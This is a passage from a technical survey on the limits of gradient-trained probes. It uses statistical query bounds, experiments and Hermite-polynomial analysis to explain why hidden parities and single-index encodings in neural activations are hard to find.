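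The bound is much weaker when the learner knows that the set is small. For the 17 trillion sets of ten features, the bound at the same tolerance is about 17 million queries, far fewer than the probe makes. For a fixed k, the number of k-way parities grows polynomially in n, so parities are hard in the strict sense only when k grows with n.

The proof uses adversarial answers, which do not occur with real data. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) describes a version by Ke Yang that instead answers each query with its average over a fresh sample. The learner then needs a total number of examples at least proportional to M, again about 10³⁰ for all parities of 100 features. But this version uses a separate sample for each query, whereas all the coordinates of a probe's gradient come from the same batch. Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks rely on that shared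 batch when they store whole examples.

### SQ dimension

The SQ dimension extends the count to families whose members are only nearly uncorrelated. It is the largest number D for which the family contains D functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/D in absolute value. According to Reyzin, Avrim Blum and colleagues introduced this measure in 1994 and proved that a learner with tolerance τ needs at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries. The threshold for "nearly uncorrelated" varies between authors, but the choice doesn't affect parities because their pairwise correlations are exactly zero. The family of all parities of n features has SQ dimension 2ⁿ, and the SQ dimension of the family of k-way parities is the number of ways to choose k of the n features.

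If the SQ dimension is small, some learner can do better than guessing. The learner takes a largest set of D nearly uncorrelated functions from the family and queries the correlation of the label with each one. At least one correlation must exceed 1/D in size, because otherwise adding the target would give a larger such set. The function with that correlation, or its negative, predicts the label better than chance.

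A small SQ dimension does not guarantee high accuracy, however. Reyzin gives a family of functions in which the label is positive when one known feature is present or when a hidden parity is positive. The family's SQ dimension is 1 because all its members resemble one another. If the parity involves only other features, a probe that reads only the known feature has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of about 0.83. To do better, the probe must find the parity. A probe can therefore score fairly well even when part of an encoding is SQ-hard.

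### The same limit on gradients

Bessel's inequality also limits how much a gradient can depend on the target. In the log loss gradient of the previous section, the label appears only in the term −½E[y·∂f/∂θⱼ]. At fixed parameters, ∂f/∂θⱼ is a fixed function of the activations, so the squares of its correlations with M different parities add up to at most E[(∂f/∂θⱼ)²]. Dividing by M gives the average over targets, and adding up all the parameters gives

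average over targets of ‖½E[y·∇f]‖² ≤ G²/(4M),

where ∇f is the vector of all the derivatives ∂f/∂θⱼ and G² bounds the average of its squared length.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) prove a general form of this result in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. For any M uncorrelated targets with values +1 and −1, the gradient's variance across targets is at most G²/M. This holds for squared loss and for any classification loss that depends on y·f(h) with a slope of at most 1, including log loss. It also holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider probe can help only if its output has a larger gradient with respect to its parameters, which raises G.

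When the target can be any parity of 100 features, the part of the log loss gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ times G. When the target is a parity of ten of those features, the limit is about 10⁻⁷ times G. The sampling error in this part of the gradient, over N examples, can be as large as G/(2√N), which falls to the limit on the signal only when N reaches M. For parities of ten features, M is 17 trillion. A probe can therefore fail on ten features even when it makes more queries than the lower bound requires, because the bound allows for the best possible queries, while a probe's queries carry almost no signal for a typical target.

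At almost any point in training, the gradient is nearly the same for almost every target. Abbe and Sandon compare the actual run with the "junk flow", their term for the path training would take on random labels. If noise hides the small differences between the gradients, the two paths stay close and the final probe is nearly independent of the target. The proof requires some noise, because an exact gradient would still contain the signal. In their version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that each gradient has an arbitrary error, which can be much smaller than machine precision.

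They also tested the prediction on random parities, in which each feature belongs to the hidden set with probability one half. Their network had one hidden layer with ten times as many ReLU units as there were features, enough to represent every target. They trained it on hinge loss, which is zero once an example is classified correctly by a sufficient margin. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added features, and at around 30 features the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

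### A flat surface without bad minima

A parity can be hard to learn even if the loss surface has no bad local minima for training to get stuck in. The surface is almost flat in most places, and its slope hardly depends on where the solution is. Restarting the probe from other random weights is therefore unlikely to help.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, prove that tree tensor networks can have both properties. These models combine their inputs through a tree of maps, each linear in any one of its inputs when the others are held fixed. They can represent any parity as a tree of XORs, so learning them is as hard for statistical queries as learning parities. If the network can represent the target, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest possible for the function they compute is a global minimum. From any other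 point that is not optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along it.

Very flat saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, can slow training instead. For the parity of n features, Furman and colleagues find a saddle of order at least n/2 around a half-learned solution. With 100 features, the loss near it falls no faster than about the 50th power of the distance travelled, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by something like 10⁻⁵⁰. This result is for tree tensor networks, and the loss surfaces of MLP probes can also contain bad minima. But it shows that a parity can be hard to learn even without bad minima.

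### One known parity

All these bounds are vacuous when M = 1. If the concept is known to be the parity of features 3, 17 and 42, a researcher can compute that product and give it to a linear probe, or set the weights of an MLP by hand. The order in which a network reads the features may also be enough to make a parity learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the features.

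Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that the usual theorem shows only that each algorithm has some parity it cannot learn, which may differ between algorithms. A proof that the particular encoding in a given network is hard to learn must therefore use some property of the learner, such as a probe's random starting weights.

### When random weights make one function hard

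If two sets S and T have the same size, some permutation of the features turns S into T. We can train one probe on the parity of S from some starting weights. We can then train a second on the parity of T from the same weights, applying the permutation to the first-layer weights and to the features of every example. Each hidden unit in the second probe receives the same total input as the corresponding unit in the first, so the outputs and losses are equal, and the updates are equal up to the permutation. This holds at every step, so the final probes are equally accurate.

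Independent and identically distributed starting weights are as likely after the permutation as before it, so a probe is equally likely to learn either parity, provided the permutation also leaves the distribution of features unchanged. A probe that could usually learn one 50-way parity of 100 features could therefore usually learn any of the roughly 10²⁹ others, which the counting argument rules out for statistical queries.

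Abbe and Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), extend the argument from parities to other targets and symmetries, with explicit bounds. They define the alignment C of a target as the largest average squared correlation that a single function of unit size can have with all the transformed copies of the target. For a k-way parity, C is one divided by the number of sets of size k. They then consider noisy gradient descent on squared loss, with step size η, a cap R on the length of the network's own gradient, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight at each step. After t steps, the probability of having lowered the loss by at least ε compared with always outputting zero is at most

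ηR·√(tC)/(2σ) + C/ε.

For a probe trained for 100,000 steps with noise of ηR/1000, and with ε = 0.01, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a 50-way parity of 100 features and about 4% for a 10-way parity.

Most MLP probes have the required symmetry. The symmetry needs a fully connected first layer with independent, identically distributed starting weights and no connections that skip this layer. Adam preserves the symmetry because it applies the same rule to every coordinate, but the bound above is for noisy gradient descent.

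Features in real activations may lie along arbitrary directions rather than coordinate axes. If the starting weights are Gaussian and the feature directions are perpendicular and of equal length, a hidden unit's starting weights along those directions are also independent Gaussians. Plain gradient descent then behaves as if the features were the coordinates. With Adam this is only approximately true, because Adam scales each coordinate of the activations separately.

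Unequal features are a larger problem, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà leave the case of approximate symmetry open. If the relevant features are also the strongest, a probe may find their parity more easily than most other parities of the same size.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà also use symmetry to obtain a result for ordinary SGD, with no noise added to the gradients. Their target is the sum of all the features modulo 8, with Gaussian noise in the labels. A program written for this target could learn it easily. But when a fully connected network starts from independent weights whose distribution is symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of the features does not change its chance of success. A network that could learn the sum could therefore also learn it after an unknown set of features had changed sign. That would solve a version of learning parities from noisy labels, which cryptographers believe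 is infeasible. The result extends to small batches and repeated passes over the same data, both of which are common when training probes. It applies to noisy labels and relies on the widely accepted but unproven assumption that this parity problem is infeasible.

### Parities of almost all the features

The permutation argument weakens as the hidden set approaches the full set. Among 100 features there are 4,950 sets of size 98, 100 sets of size 99 and one set of size 100. No permutation changes the full parity, so the argument does not show that it is hard to learn. In experiments, however, networks with Gaussian starting weights also fail to learn it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà left this problem open, and two papers from 2025 have since answered it for networks with one hidden layer.

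Whether such a network can learn the full parity depends on its starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can do so perfectly if every first-layer weight starts at random as +1 or −1. Each hidden unit then computes a sum of n terms wᵢxᵢ, all equal to +1 or −1. This sum determines how many terms are negative, and hence their product, which is the full parity up to a sign that depends only on the weights. Training only has to combine the units, and with enough of them, one step of gradient descent on the output weights is sufficient. The proof uses a width of order n⁴ for ReLU units, or n² for ReLU units with a cap on their output. It also covers parities that leave out a fixed number of features, but the required width grows with that number.

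Gaussian weights remove this advantage, since the number of negative terms can no longer be determined from the sum. Shoshani and Shamir measured the difference by the correlation between the parity of S and whether a hidden unit is active. For Gaussian weights and no offset, they prove that the average square of this correlation is below 6·exp(−|S|/4), where |S| is the number of features in S. For the full parity of 101 features, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 8 × 10⁻⁶. With weights of equal size, it is about 0.04.

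The proof writes the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs, x and x′. For random Gaussian weights, the probability that both inputs activate the unit depends only on the angle between them, so it can be expanded in powers of x·x′/n. Powers below |S| average to zero when multiplied by the two parities, because none of their terms contains every feature in S. Only the higher powers remain, and their total contribution is exponentially small.

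This replaces the average over targets in the earlier gradient bound with an average over starting weights, so the target can be a single known function. Shoshani and Shamir conclude that noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss needs a number of steps exponential in |S| to make meaningful progress. The constants are so large that for 100 hidden units, 4,096 inputs, 100,000 steps and starting weights of standard deviation 1/64, the theorem applies only to parities of about 1,300 features or more. The theorem also assumes that training adds noise as large as the starting weights at every step, which no ordinary probe does.

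Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues need far less noise. They define gradient alignment as the average squared distance between the gradient on the true labels and the gradient on random labels, taken over the starting weights. If the alignment is exponentially small, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss cannot beat guessing in a polynomial number of steps. They prove that the alignment is this small for Gaussian starting weights and any parity of at least half the features. The proof does not cover hinge loss or log loss. In numerical checks on a single unit with hinge loss, the alignment stayed small during a few steps of training on random labels.

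Their experiments suggest that starting weights of +1 and −1 are a rare exception. They trained networks with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 features, using hinge loss and batches of 64. Accuracy fell as they added more Gaussian noise to the starting weights. The networks still learned something at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, but not when they increased the number of features. Setting a fraction of the weights to zero prevented learning, and so did drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

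Probes usually start from Gaussian or uniform weights rather than weights of +1 and −1, so this exception seldom applies. A hidden parity in real activations would also involve only a small fraction of the thousands of available directions. Weights of +1 and −1 would not help there, because the irrelevant features also change the count. They might help a researcher who has already narrowed the search to a few dozen features and suspects that the concept depends on nearly all of them.

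## How large a parity can a probe find with realistic data and computing power?

An MLP probe on 4,096 features with about 100,000 labelled examples can probably find a hidden XOR. A 3-way parity is doubtful. The probe almost certainly cannot find a 4-way parity, although the lower bound alone does not rule it out. These estimates rest on counting arguments, proofs for special networks and experiments with far fewer features, so the largest parity the probe can find could easily be one feature larger or smaller.

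### A budget for 4,096 features

Suppose the activations carry 4,096 independent, balanced features. Real activations are less uniform, which can make the search easier. A learner with N examples has a tolerance of about 1/√N, so by the counting argument of the previous section, it needs about M/N queries to search M candidate parities.

| Parity | Candidates | Queries needed with 100,000 examples |
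|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 8.4 million | 84 |
| 3-way | 11 billion | 114,000 |
| 4-way | 12 trillion | 117 million |
| 5-way | 9.6 quadrillion | 96 billion |

A probe with 244 hidden units has about a million parameters. Training it for 10,000 steps computes 10 billion gradient coordinates, each of which counts as one query. That is enough queries for 4-way parities but only about a tenth of what 5-way parities need. If all 10 billion answers must be accurate at once with 99% probability, the tolerance rises to about 7.5/√N, and 4-way parities need 6.6 billion queries, which is still within the 10 billion available.

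Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, state the bound as a trade between four resources: the number of parameters r, the number of steps T, the precision τ of the gradient, and luck. If

rT/(τ²δ) ≤ M/2,

then for at least one of the M parities, training follows a path that does not depend on the target at all, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the probe above and 5-way parities, ignoring logarithmic factors, that probability is at least 79%. Their version assumes adversarial errors of size τ in the gradients, but it covers repeated passes over a fixed dataset.

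The calculation so far is generous because it assumes that every step uses all 100,000 examples. With batches of 256, each answer has only the precision that 256 examples allow. The requirement then becomes

parameters × steps × batch size ≥ number of candidates,

and the left side is 2.6 trillion, which is enough for 3-way parities but not for 4-way ones. Averaging the gradients of several steps makes each answer more precise but leaves fewer separate answers, so the product stays the same. Since such bounds do not formally cover ordinary SGD, the budget is a guide and not a proof.

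### What gradient descent can provably find

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) complements the lower bounds with a positive result, proving that a variant of SGD learns k-way parities of d features from about d^(k−1) examples. For 4,096 features, that is about 4 thousand examples for k = 2, 17 million for k = 3 and 69 billion for k = 4.

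Each hidden unit in the network computes (w·x)ᵏ, and its weights start at random as +1 or −1. The output weights stay fixed, and the loss is the correlation loss. The optimiser is sign SGD. At every step it shrinks all the hidden weights slightly, then moves each one by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, unless the gradient for that weight is below a threshold.

The expected gradient is zero for an irrelevant feature's weight and initially has size k! for a relevant feature's weight. In about half of the units, the gradient pushes the relevant weights away from zero and exactly cancels the shrinkage, so they stay at +1 or −1. The other weights in those units and all the weights in the remaining units decay exponentially. After a number of steps proportional to k·log d, the network depends almost entirely on the k relevant features.

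The noise in the gradient determines how many examples are needed. Each example contributes a term of size k·|w·x|^(k−1) to the gradient. Since |w·x| is typically about √d, this is about k·d^((k−1)/2). Averaging over B examples divides the noise by √B. For the noise to fall below the signal of k!, B must exceed roughly d^(k−1)/((k−1)!)².

The full theorem hides large constants. It requires a batch of at least

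C · 2ᵏ · d^(k−1)/((k−1)!)²

examples, multiplied by k + 1 logarithmic factors, where C is an unspecified large constant. For an XOR among 4,096 features, with a failure probability of 1% and a step size of 0.1, this comes to about half a billion examples times C, not 4 thousand. In practice much smaller batches can work. Kou and colleagues reached 99.7%, 97.8% and 96.9% accuracy on 2-way, 3-way and 4-way parities with batches of 64, 256 and 2,048. But these problems had only 8, 16 and 20 features. Eight features have just 256 possible inputs, so the experiments say little about 4,096.

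The construction also differs from a probe because its activation function, zᵏ, is chosen to suit the size of the parity, and its features must lie along the coordinate axes. Kou and colleagues name unknown coordinate systems as a limitation of sign SGD. The case for XOR is stronger, because they also cite a 2023 proof by Glasgow that ordinary SGD on ReLU networks with log loss can learn it, again from about d examples up to logarithmic factors.

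### Why the two calculations differ

According to the lower bound, a probe with a million parameters might find a 4-way parity after processing 12 million examples, counting repeats. The result of Kou and colleagues requires about 69 billion, nearly 6,000 times as many, although it matches the lower bound's dependence on d up to logarithmic factors.

The two statements are compatible because the bound is on the number of queries and the theorem is on the number of examples. A network with m hidden units has about m·d first-layer weights, and each example helps to answer one query per weight. Multiplying d^(k−1) examples by m·d weights gives m·dᵏ, which exceeds the roughly dᵏ/k! candidates by a factor of m·k!, or 244 × 24 for a 4-way parity and the probe above. The lower bound treats every hidden unit as a separate search, whereas the theorem requires only a number of units that depends on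 k, and adding more does not reduce the data required.

The lower bound also counts the queries at every step as new. But while the loss is flat, the weights hardly change, so each step almost repeats the previous step's queries. A probe that passes over the same 100,000 examples thousands of times therefore gains much less than one would expect from the count of 10¹⁰.

Barzilai and Shamir prove a bound for ordinary SGD that supports the more pessimistic figure. For a broad set of networks, SGD needs at least about d^(k−1) fresh examples when the target has information exponent k ≥ 2. The information exponent is the lowest degree at which the label correlates with a polynomial of the hidden directions. A product of the signs of k perpendicular hidden directions, the continuous counterpart of a k-way parity, has information exponent k.

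### Experiments on small parities

The largest systematic test of ordinary training is historical by now. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of two, three and four features out of 10, 20 or 30. They used fifteen architecture settings:

- six MLPs with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or polynomial activations;
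- eight networks with a single unit whose activation function was a zigzag, a polynomial or a sine, with or without a trainable output layer;
- one network that multiplies k linear functions of the input, which they call a PolyNet.

They combined these settings with three kinds of random starting weights, three losses, including log loss, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. A combination counted as a success if, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs classified all 8,192 test examples correctly within 100,000 steps. Every combination succeeded. MLPs with only k hidden units and Transformers also learned the parities, but only with batches of at least 16.

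These results show that ordinary networks can learn small parities, even without a specially designed initialization. But the criterion is lenient, because it could be met even if four runs in five failed. The searches were also small. Thirty features have 27,405 4-way parities, which a computer can check one by one in seconds, while 4,096 features have about 400 million times as many.

If training time for a k-way parity over n features grew as n^(k−1), going from 30 to 4,096 features would multiply it by about 140 for an XOR, 19,000 for a 3-way parity and 2.5 million for a 4-way parity. But Barak and colleagues found that the exponent worsened on larger problems, so estimates extrapolated from small problems are likely to be too optimistic.

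### Progress that the loss does not show

In almost all of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that the network was not searching at random for the right features. A random search would succeed most often at the beginning, but they saw no early successes in a million runs of one setup. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on the random examples. It also varied with k, although nothing in the network favoured functions of few features.

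The explanation starts from the gradient of a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1. Under the correlation loss, the gradient for a relevant feature is, up to sign, the correlation between the unit being active and the product of the other k − 1 relevant features. For an irrelevant feature, the product has k + 1 factors, because it includes that feature and all k relevant ones. The unit is active when most features are positive, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with products of few features than with products of many. The relevant features therefore have slightly larger gradients from the first step.

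With 4,095 features (an odd number avoids ties), the gradient for each relevant feature is about 0.006 when the target is an XOR and about 0.0000015 when it is a 4-way parity. The sampling error falls to the size of the gradient after roughly 13,000 examples for the XOR and 220 billion for the 4-way parity. For 3-way parities, this unit gives no signal, because a majority vote has zero correlation with any product of two features. The proof for MLPs therefore covers only even k. However, 3-way parities posed no special difficulty in the experiments, where the starting weights were more varied.

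A version of the PolyNet shows why such a steady signal produces a sudden drop in the error. Let the network multiply four linear functions, each reading a separate group of 1,024 features, with one relevant feature in each group. All weights start at 1. The expected gradient is zero for the irrelevant weights, so they stay there. The four relevant weights are equal by symmetry, and their common value w grows at the rate

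dw/dt = w³,

because each weight's gradient is the product of the other three. The relevant feature begins to dominate its group when w reaches about √1,024 = 32. Solving the equation shows that 99.9% of the time needed for w to grow without limit has passed by then. Accuracy stays close to chance for nearly the whole run even though the relevant weights grow at every moment.

Barak and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that would reveal this progress. They found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew during the plateau, and that it grew differently when the labels came from a parity than when they were pure noise.

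### More hidden units in place of more data

Barak and colleagues trained on unlimited fresh data and found that widening the network soon stopped reducing the number of training steps. Width matters more when labelled examples are scarce. Edelman and colleagues trained networks about 200,000 times, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps, and the widest learned parities from far fewer than nᵏ examples.

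They explain this by treating each hidden unit as a separate search, some of which start in a favorable position by chance. To make this precise, they start each unit with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen features and 0 on the rest. A unit's chosen features include all k relevant ones with probability about (s/n)ᵏ. Such a unit needs only about s^(k−1) examples to identify the relevant features, because the features with weight 0 add no noise.

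With s = 64 and 4,096 features, about one unit in 17 million is lucky for a 4-way parity, but that unit needs only about 260,000 examples instead of 69 billion. With s = 256, about one unit in 4,000 is lucky for a 3-way parity, and it needs 65,000 examples by the same reasoning. A wide probe with a sparse start might then find a 3-way parity with a realistic dataset. However, the theorem covers only even k, which excludes the 3-way case, and it omits constants that depend on k. It also includes an extra factor of n² in the number of examples, which Edelman and colleagues say can be removed by truncating the gradients. Most importantly, a sparse start helps only if the relevant features lie along coordinates of the activations. If they lie along arbitrary directions, each one is spread over thousands of coordinates and no unit is lucky.

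*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) replaces the number of hidden units with their effective width, which is the number of independent functions needed to approximate all of their outputs to a given accuracy. Two hundred units that compute almost the same function have an effective width of about one.

They consider learners that leave the first layer unchanged when every gradient answer is zero. If the initial effective width is too small, some target is compatible with zeros throughout, so the first layer never moves, however many steps the learner takes. For k-way parities, and for starting weights that are not negative, the critical effective width R satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

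N · R ≈ d^(k−1),

where N is the number of fresh examples. With 100,000 examples and 4,096 features, R is about 170 for a 3-way parity and 690,000 for a 4-way one. A probe with 244 hidden units would be near the limit for the first and hopelessly short for the second.

That comparison is the main reason to call 3-way parities doubtful rather than impossible. The constants could move the limit by a large factor, and the networks that reach it have units designed to cover every combination of features. The proven lower bound on the effective width also depends on the assumption about negative weights, and is smaller by a factor of d without it. Singh and colleagues only conjecture that the stronger version describes typical training. Their experiments used 3-way parities of 5 to 11 features. The total effective width over a training run grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts, but even 11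 features have only 165 such parities.

### Faster optimisers

Changing the optimiser can shorten the plateau. Networks trained on a small fixed dataset often fit the training examples long before they do better than chance on new ones. Barak's and Edelman's groups both observed this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, with parities.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to the gradient of a weight matrix usually being much larger in some directions than in others, which makes training fast in some directions and very slow in others. Their method keeps the directions but makes the gradient equally large in all of them. In a linear example where one feature has a small variance ε, ordinary gradient descent can take about 1/ε steps to generalise, while the number of steps for a modified version does not depend on ε. On sparse parities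 and modular arithmetic, the full method generalised much earlier than ordinary gradient descent.

Making all directions equally strong could substantially help a probe find a parity that it would eventually find anyway. It does not enlarge the budget, because the query bound already allows any processing of the gradients. If the signal is smaller than the sampling error, this rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal.

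### Reading a flat loss curve

A balanced concept may be absent from the activations, or it may be a parity that the probe has not yet found. Either way, the probe's log loss on new examples stays at one bit or rises as the probe overfits, so the loss curve does not distinguish the two cases.

Common training practices make the confusion worse. Hewitt and Liang's schedule halves the step size after each pass without improvement, so ten such passes would cut it to about a thousandth of its original value and effectively end the search during the plateau. Early stopping has the same effect. In a run that would eventually grok, training accuracy is at first perfect while accuracy on new data stays at chance. A researcher could mistake this for ordinary overfitting and stop the run.

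Weight changes can be some evidence of progress that is not visible in the loss. A researcher can train a second probe on shuffled labels from the same starting weights and compare the largest weight changes in the two runs. If the weights consistently move further with the true labels, the probe is probably making progress, and longer training is worthwhile. If they do not, the concept may still be present. For example, with a 4-way parity among 4,096 features and 100,000 examples, the signal in a typical gradient is hundreds of times smaller than the noise, so the weights move almost as they would with random labels.

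## Which other encodings are hard for gradient-trained probes?

Parities combine two-valued features, but some encodings of continuous activations are just as hard for a gradient-trained probe because, as with parities, a partly correct solution predicts the label barely better than a wrong one. The simplest cases involve a single hidden direction. Others come from neural networks, some with only one hidden layer.

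### One hidden direction

Suppose the activations h are d independent standard Gaussian variables, and the label depends only on z = u·h, where u is an unknown unit vector. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The distribution of z is standard Gaussian for every u. A researcher who knew u could plot the label against z to see how they are related, so the hard part is finding u.

Hermite polynomials take over the role of parities here. The first four are

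H₁ = z, H₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, H₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, H₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

For Gaussian z, the normalized Hermite polynomials H_k(z) with k ≥ 1 each have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent of a label y is the lowest k ≥ 1 for which E[y·H_k(z)] is not zero. The table gives a balanced label for each of the first four exponents.

| The label is +1 when | Information exponent k | Size of E[y·H_k(z)] |
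|---|---|---|
| z is positive | 1 | 0.80 |
| z is more than 0.674 away from zero | 2 | 0.61 |
| z is above 1.177, or between −1.177 and 0 | 3 | 0.45 |
| z is between 0.51 and 1.59 away from zero | 4 | 0.33 |

The first label is linear, and its correlation with z is the average of |z|. The quadratic label stays the same when z changes sign, so it correlates with z² but not with z. For the cubic label, y·z equals |z| when |z| is above √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.177 and −|z| when it is below. This threshold makes the two parts cancel on average, so the label has no correlation with z. The label also changes sign with z, so it has no correlation with H₂, and H₃ is the first Hermite polynomial it correlates with.

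Formulas of the same degree can have different exponents. The numerical label z³ has exponent 1, because z³·z averages 3, but the numerical label z³ − 3z has exponent 3. The sign of z³ − 3z has exponent 1.

Exponents above 2 depend on exact cancellation, and Barzilai and Shamir note that most functions have an exponent of at most 2. If the threshold in the cubic label moves from 1.177 to 1.1, the label has a correlation of 0.07 with z and its exponent drops to 1. But the size of the first nonzero correlation can matter as much as its degree. With 4,096 activations, finding u from a correlation this weak still takes roughly 760,000 examples.

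### What a high exponent costs

Suppose a hidden unit of the probe has weights in the direction w, and let m be the cosine of the angle between w and u. The correlation between H_k(w·h) and H_k(u·h) is mᵏ, and Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. The correlation between the unit's output and a label with information exponent k therefore contains only terms in mᵏ and higher powers of m.

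With random starting weights, m is typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/64 for 4,096 activations. The gradient that turns w towards u depends on the derivative of the correlation with respect to m, so its size is about m^(k−1), which is 1/4,096 for the cubic label. The sampling error in that direction over N examples is about 1/√N, so the gradient exceeds this error only after about d^(k−1) examples. When k = 1, the gradient does not shrink with d, but estimating a direction in d dimensions still takes about d examples.

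These estimates match Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound for ordinary SGD, which is d^max(k−1,1) fresh examples up to constants and logarithms. Their theorem holds for step sizes up to about 1/√(dk), whereas Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues, who introduced the information exponent in 2021, had to assume steps below d^(−k/2) for k ≥ 2. For 4,096 activations and k = 3, these limits are 0.009 and 0.000004, ignoring constants. Probes with one hidden layer can have any width polynomial in d. For deeper probes, d must exceed the square of the number of first-layer units, so a probe on 4,096 activations can have at most 64 such units, even if all the constants are 1.

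Other methods can do better than ordinary SGD. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that correlational queries require either about d^max(k/2,1) examples or exponentially many queries. This is because two random directions give labels whose correlation is of order d^(−k/2), and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. They cite two methods that reach this limit, training wide three-layer networks and smoothing the loss surface. Trying every direction would need only about d examples, but an infeasible amount of computation.

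| Information exponent | Ordinary SGD, 4,096 activations | Best efficient correlational method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 17 million | 262,000 |
| 4 | 69 billion | 17 million |

These figures, which omit constants, suggest that a probe trained on 100,000 labelled examples can find a quadratic label but not a cubic one, much as it can find a hidden XOR but probably not a 3-way parity.

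### Labels with more than two values

Transforming a numerical label before training may lower its information exponent. For instance, if y = z³ − 3z, then y is greater than 2 exactly when z is greater than 2. The new label "y is greater than 2" correlates with z, so its exponent is 1 instead of 3.

Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent as the lowest k ≥ 1 for which the average of H_k(z), taken over examples with the same label value, is not always zero. They prove that it equals the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label. Every non-constant polynomial of z has a generative exponent of 1 or 2. An extreme case is y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. This label averages zero at every z, so its information exponent is infinite, but y² correlates with z² and the generative exponent is 2.

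Transforming the label cannot help when it takes only two values, because any function of the label then has the form a + b·y, which only rescales the correlations that y already has. The two exponents are therefore equal, and the cubic label in the first table remains hard under any recoding.

The way a researcher labels a concept can make it harder for a probe to learn. Damian and colleagues show that processing a label cannot lower its generative exponent, so merging classes either raises the exponent or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the original label records which of four intervals contains z, with boundaries at −1.177, 0 and 1.177. This label has generative exponent 1. Merging alternate intervals into "yes" and "no" gives the cubic label, which has exponent 3. A probe trained with cross-entropy on the four classes can use the easy signal, so it makes sense to train on all the classes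 before reducing a graded concept to two values.

Some multi-valued labels stay hard under every transformation. The label z²·exp(−z²) has a generative exponent of 4, and Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with any exponent they choose. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy label noise can also create a large gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can find, even for some labels with low exponents.

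### Waves along a hidden direction

A periodic encoding divides the activations into parallel stripes. Let the label be the sign of cos(ωz), where ω is the frequency, so that the label alternates along u with period 2π/ω. A hidden unit whose weights point in some other direction averages over many stripes, and their positive and negative labels nearly cancel.

The correlation between cos(ωz) and H_k has size

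ωᵏ·exp(−ω²/2)/√(k!)

for even k, and it is zero for odd k. Most of the wave's variance comes from polynomials of degree close to ω². If the period is one standard deviation of z, this degree is about 40. The information exponent is only 2, the same as for the quadratic label, but the correlation at degree 2 is less than one in ten million. The exponent describes how the cost grows with d for a fixed rule and ignores constants, and here the constant dominates.

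A rough calculation shows how quickly the difficulty grows. If two candidate directions have cosine m, the covariance between their labels is approximately

(16/π²)·exp(−ω²)·[cosh(ω²m) − 1].

By the reasoning behind the d^(k/2) bound, a statistical query algorithm needs about the inverse of this number of examples, unless it makes exponentially many queries. For 4,096 activations and the typical cosine of 1/64, this gives:

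| Period, in standard deviations of z | ω² | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | about 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.9 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 39.5 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |

A good guess at u doesn't help much either. If the wave's period is one standard deviation, a hidden unit that computes the right cosine along a direction 30 degrees away from u has only 0.5% of the correlation with the wave that it would have along u. At 60 degrees, the fraction is about three billionths.

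The theorem of Barzilai and Shamir on sin(u·h) with a vector u of length √d concerns a much faster wave, with about ten periods per standard deviation for 4,096 activations. They bound the expected gradient of a single hidden unit by

(1 + √d)·exp(−d(1 − ρ²)/2),

where ρ is the absolute cosine between the unit's weights and u. At a random start this is about e⁻²⁰⁴³, far below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The same proof extends their limit of exp(d^(1/3)) steps to exp(d^α) for any α below one half. The table suggests that much slower waves are already out of reach, although it does not prove this for ordinary SGD.

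*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, noisy cosine labels are hard to learn for all polynomial-time algorithms, not just statistical query methods. Without noise, lattice methods can find the direction efficiently.

### Classes with the same low moments

The moments of a class along u are the averages of z, z², z³ and so on over its examples. If a balanced label has information exponent k, the two classes have the same moments up to order k − 1. For example, the two classes of the fourth label in the first table have the same mean, variance and third moment, even though they never overlap along u.

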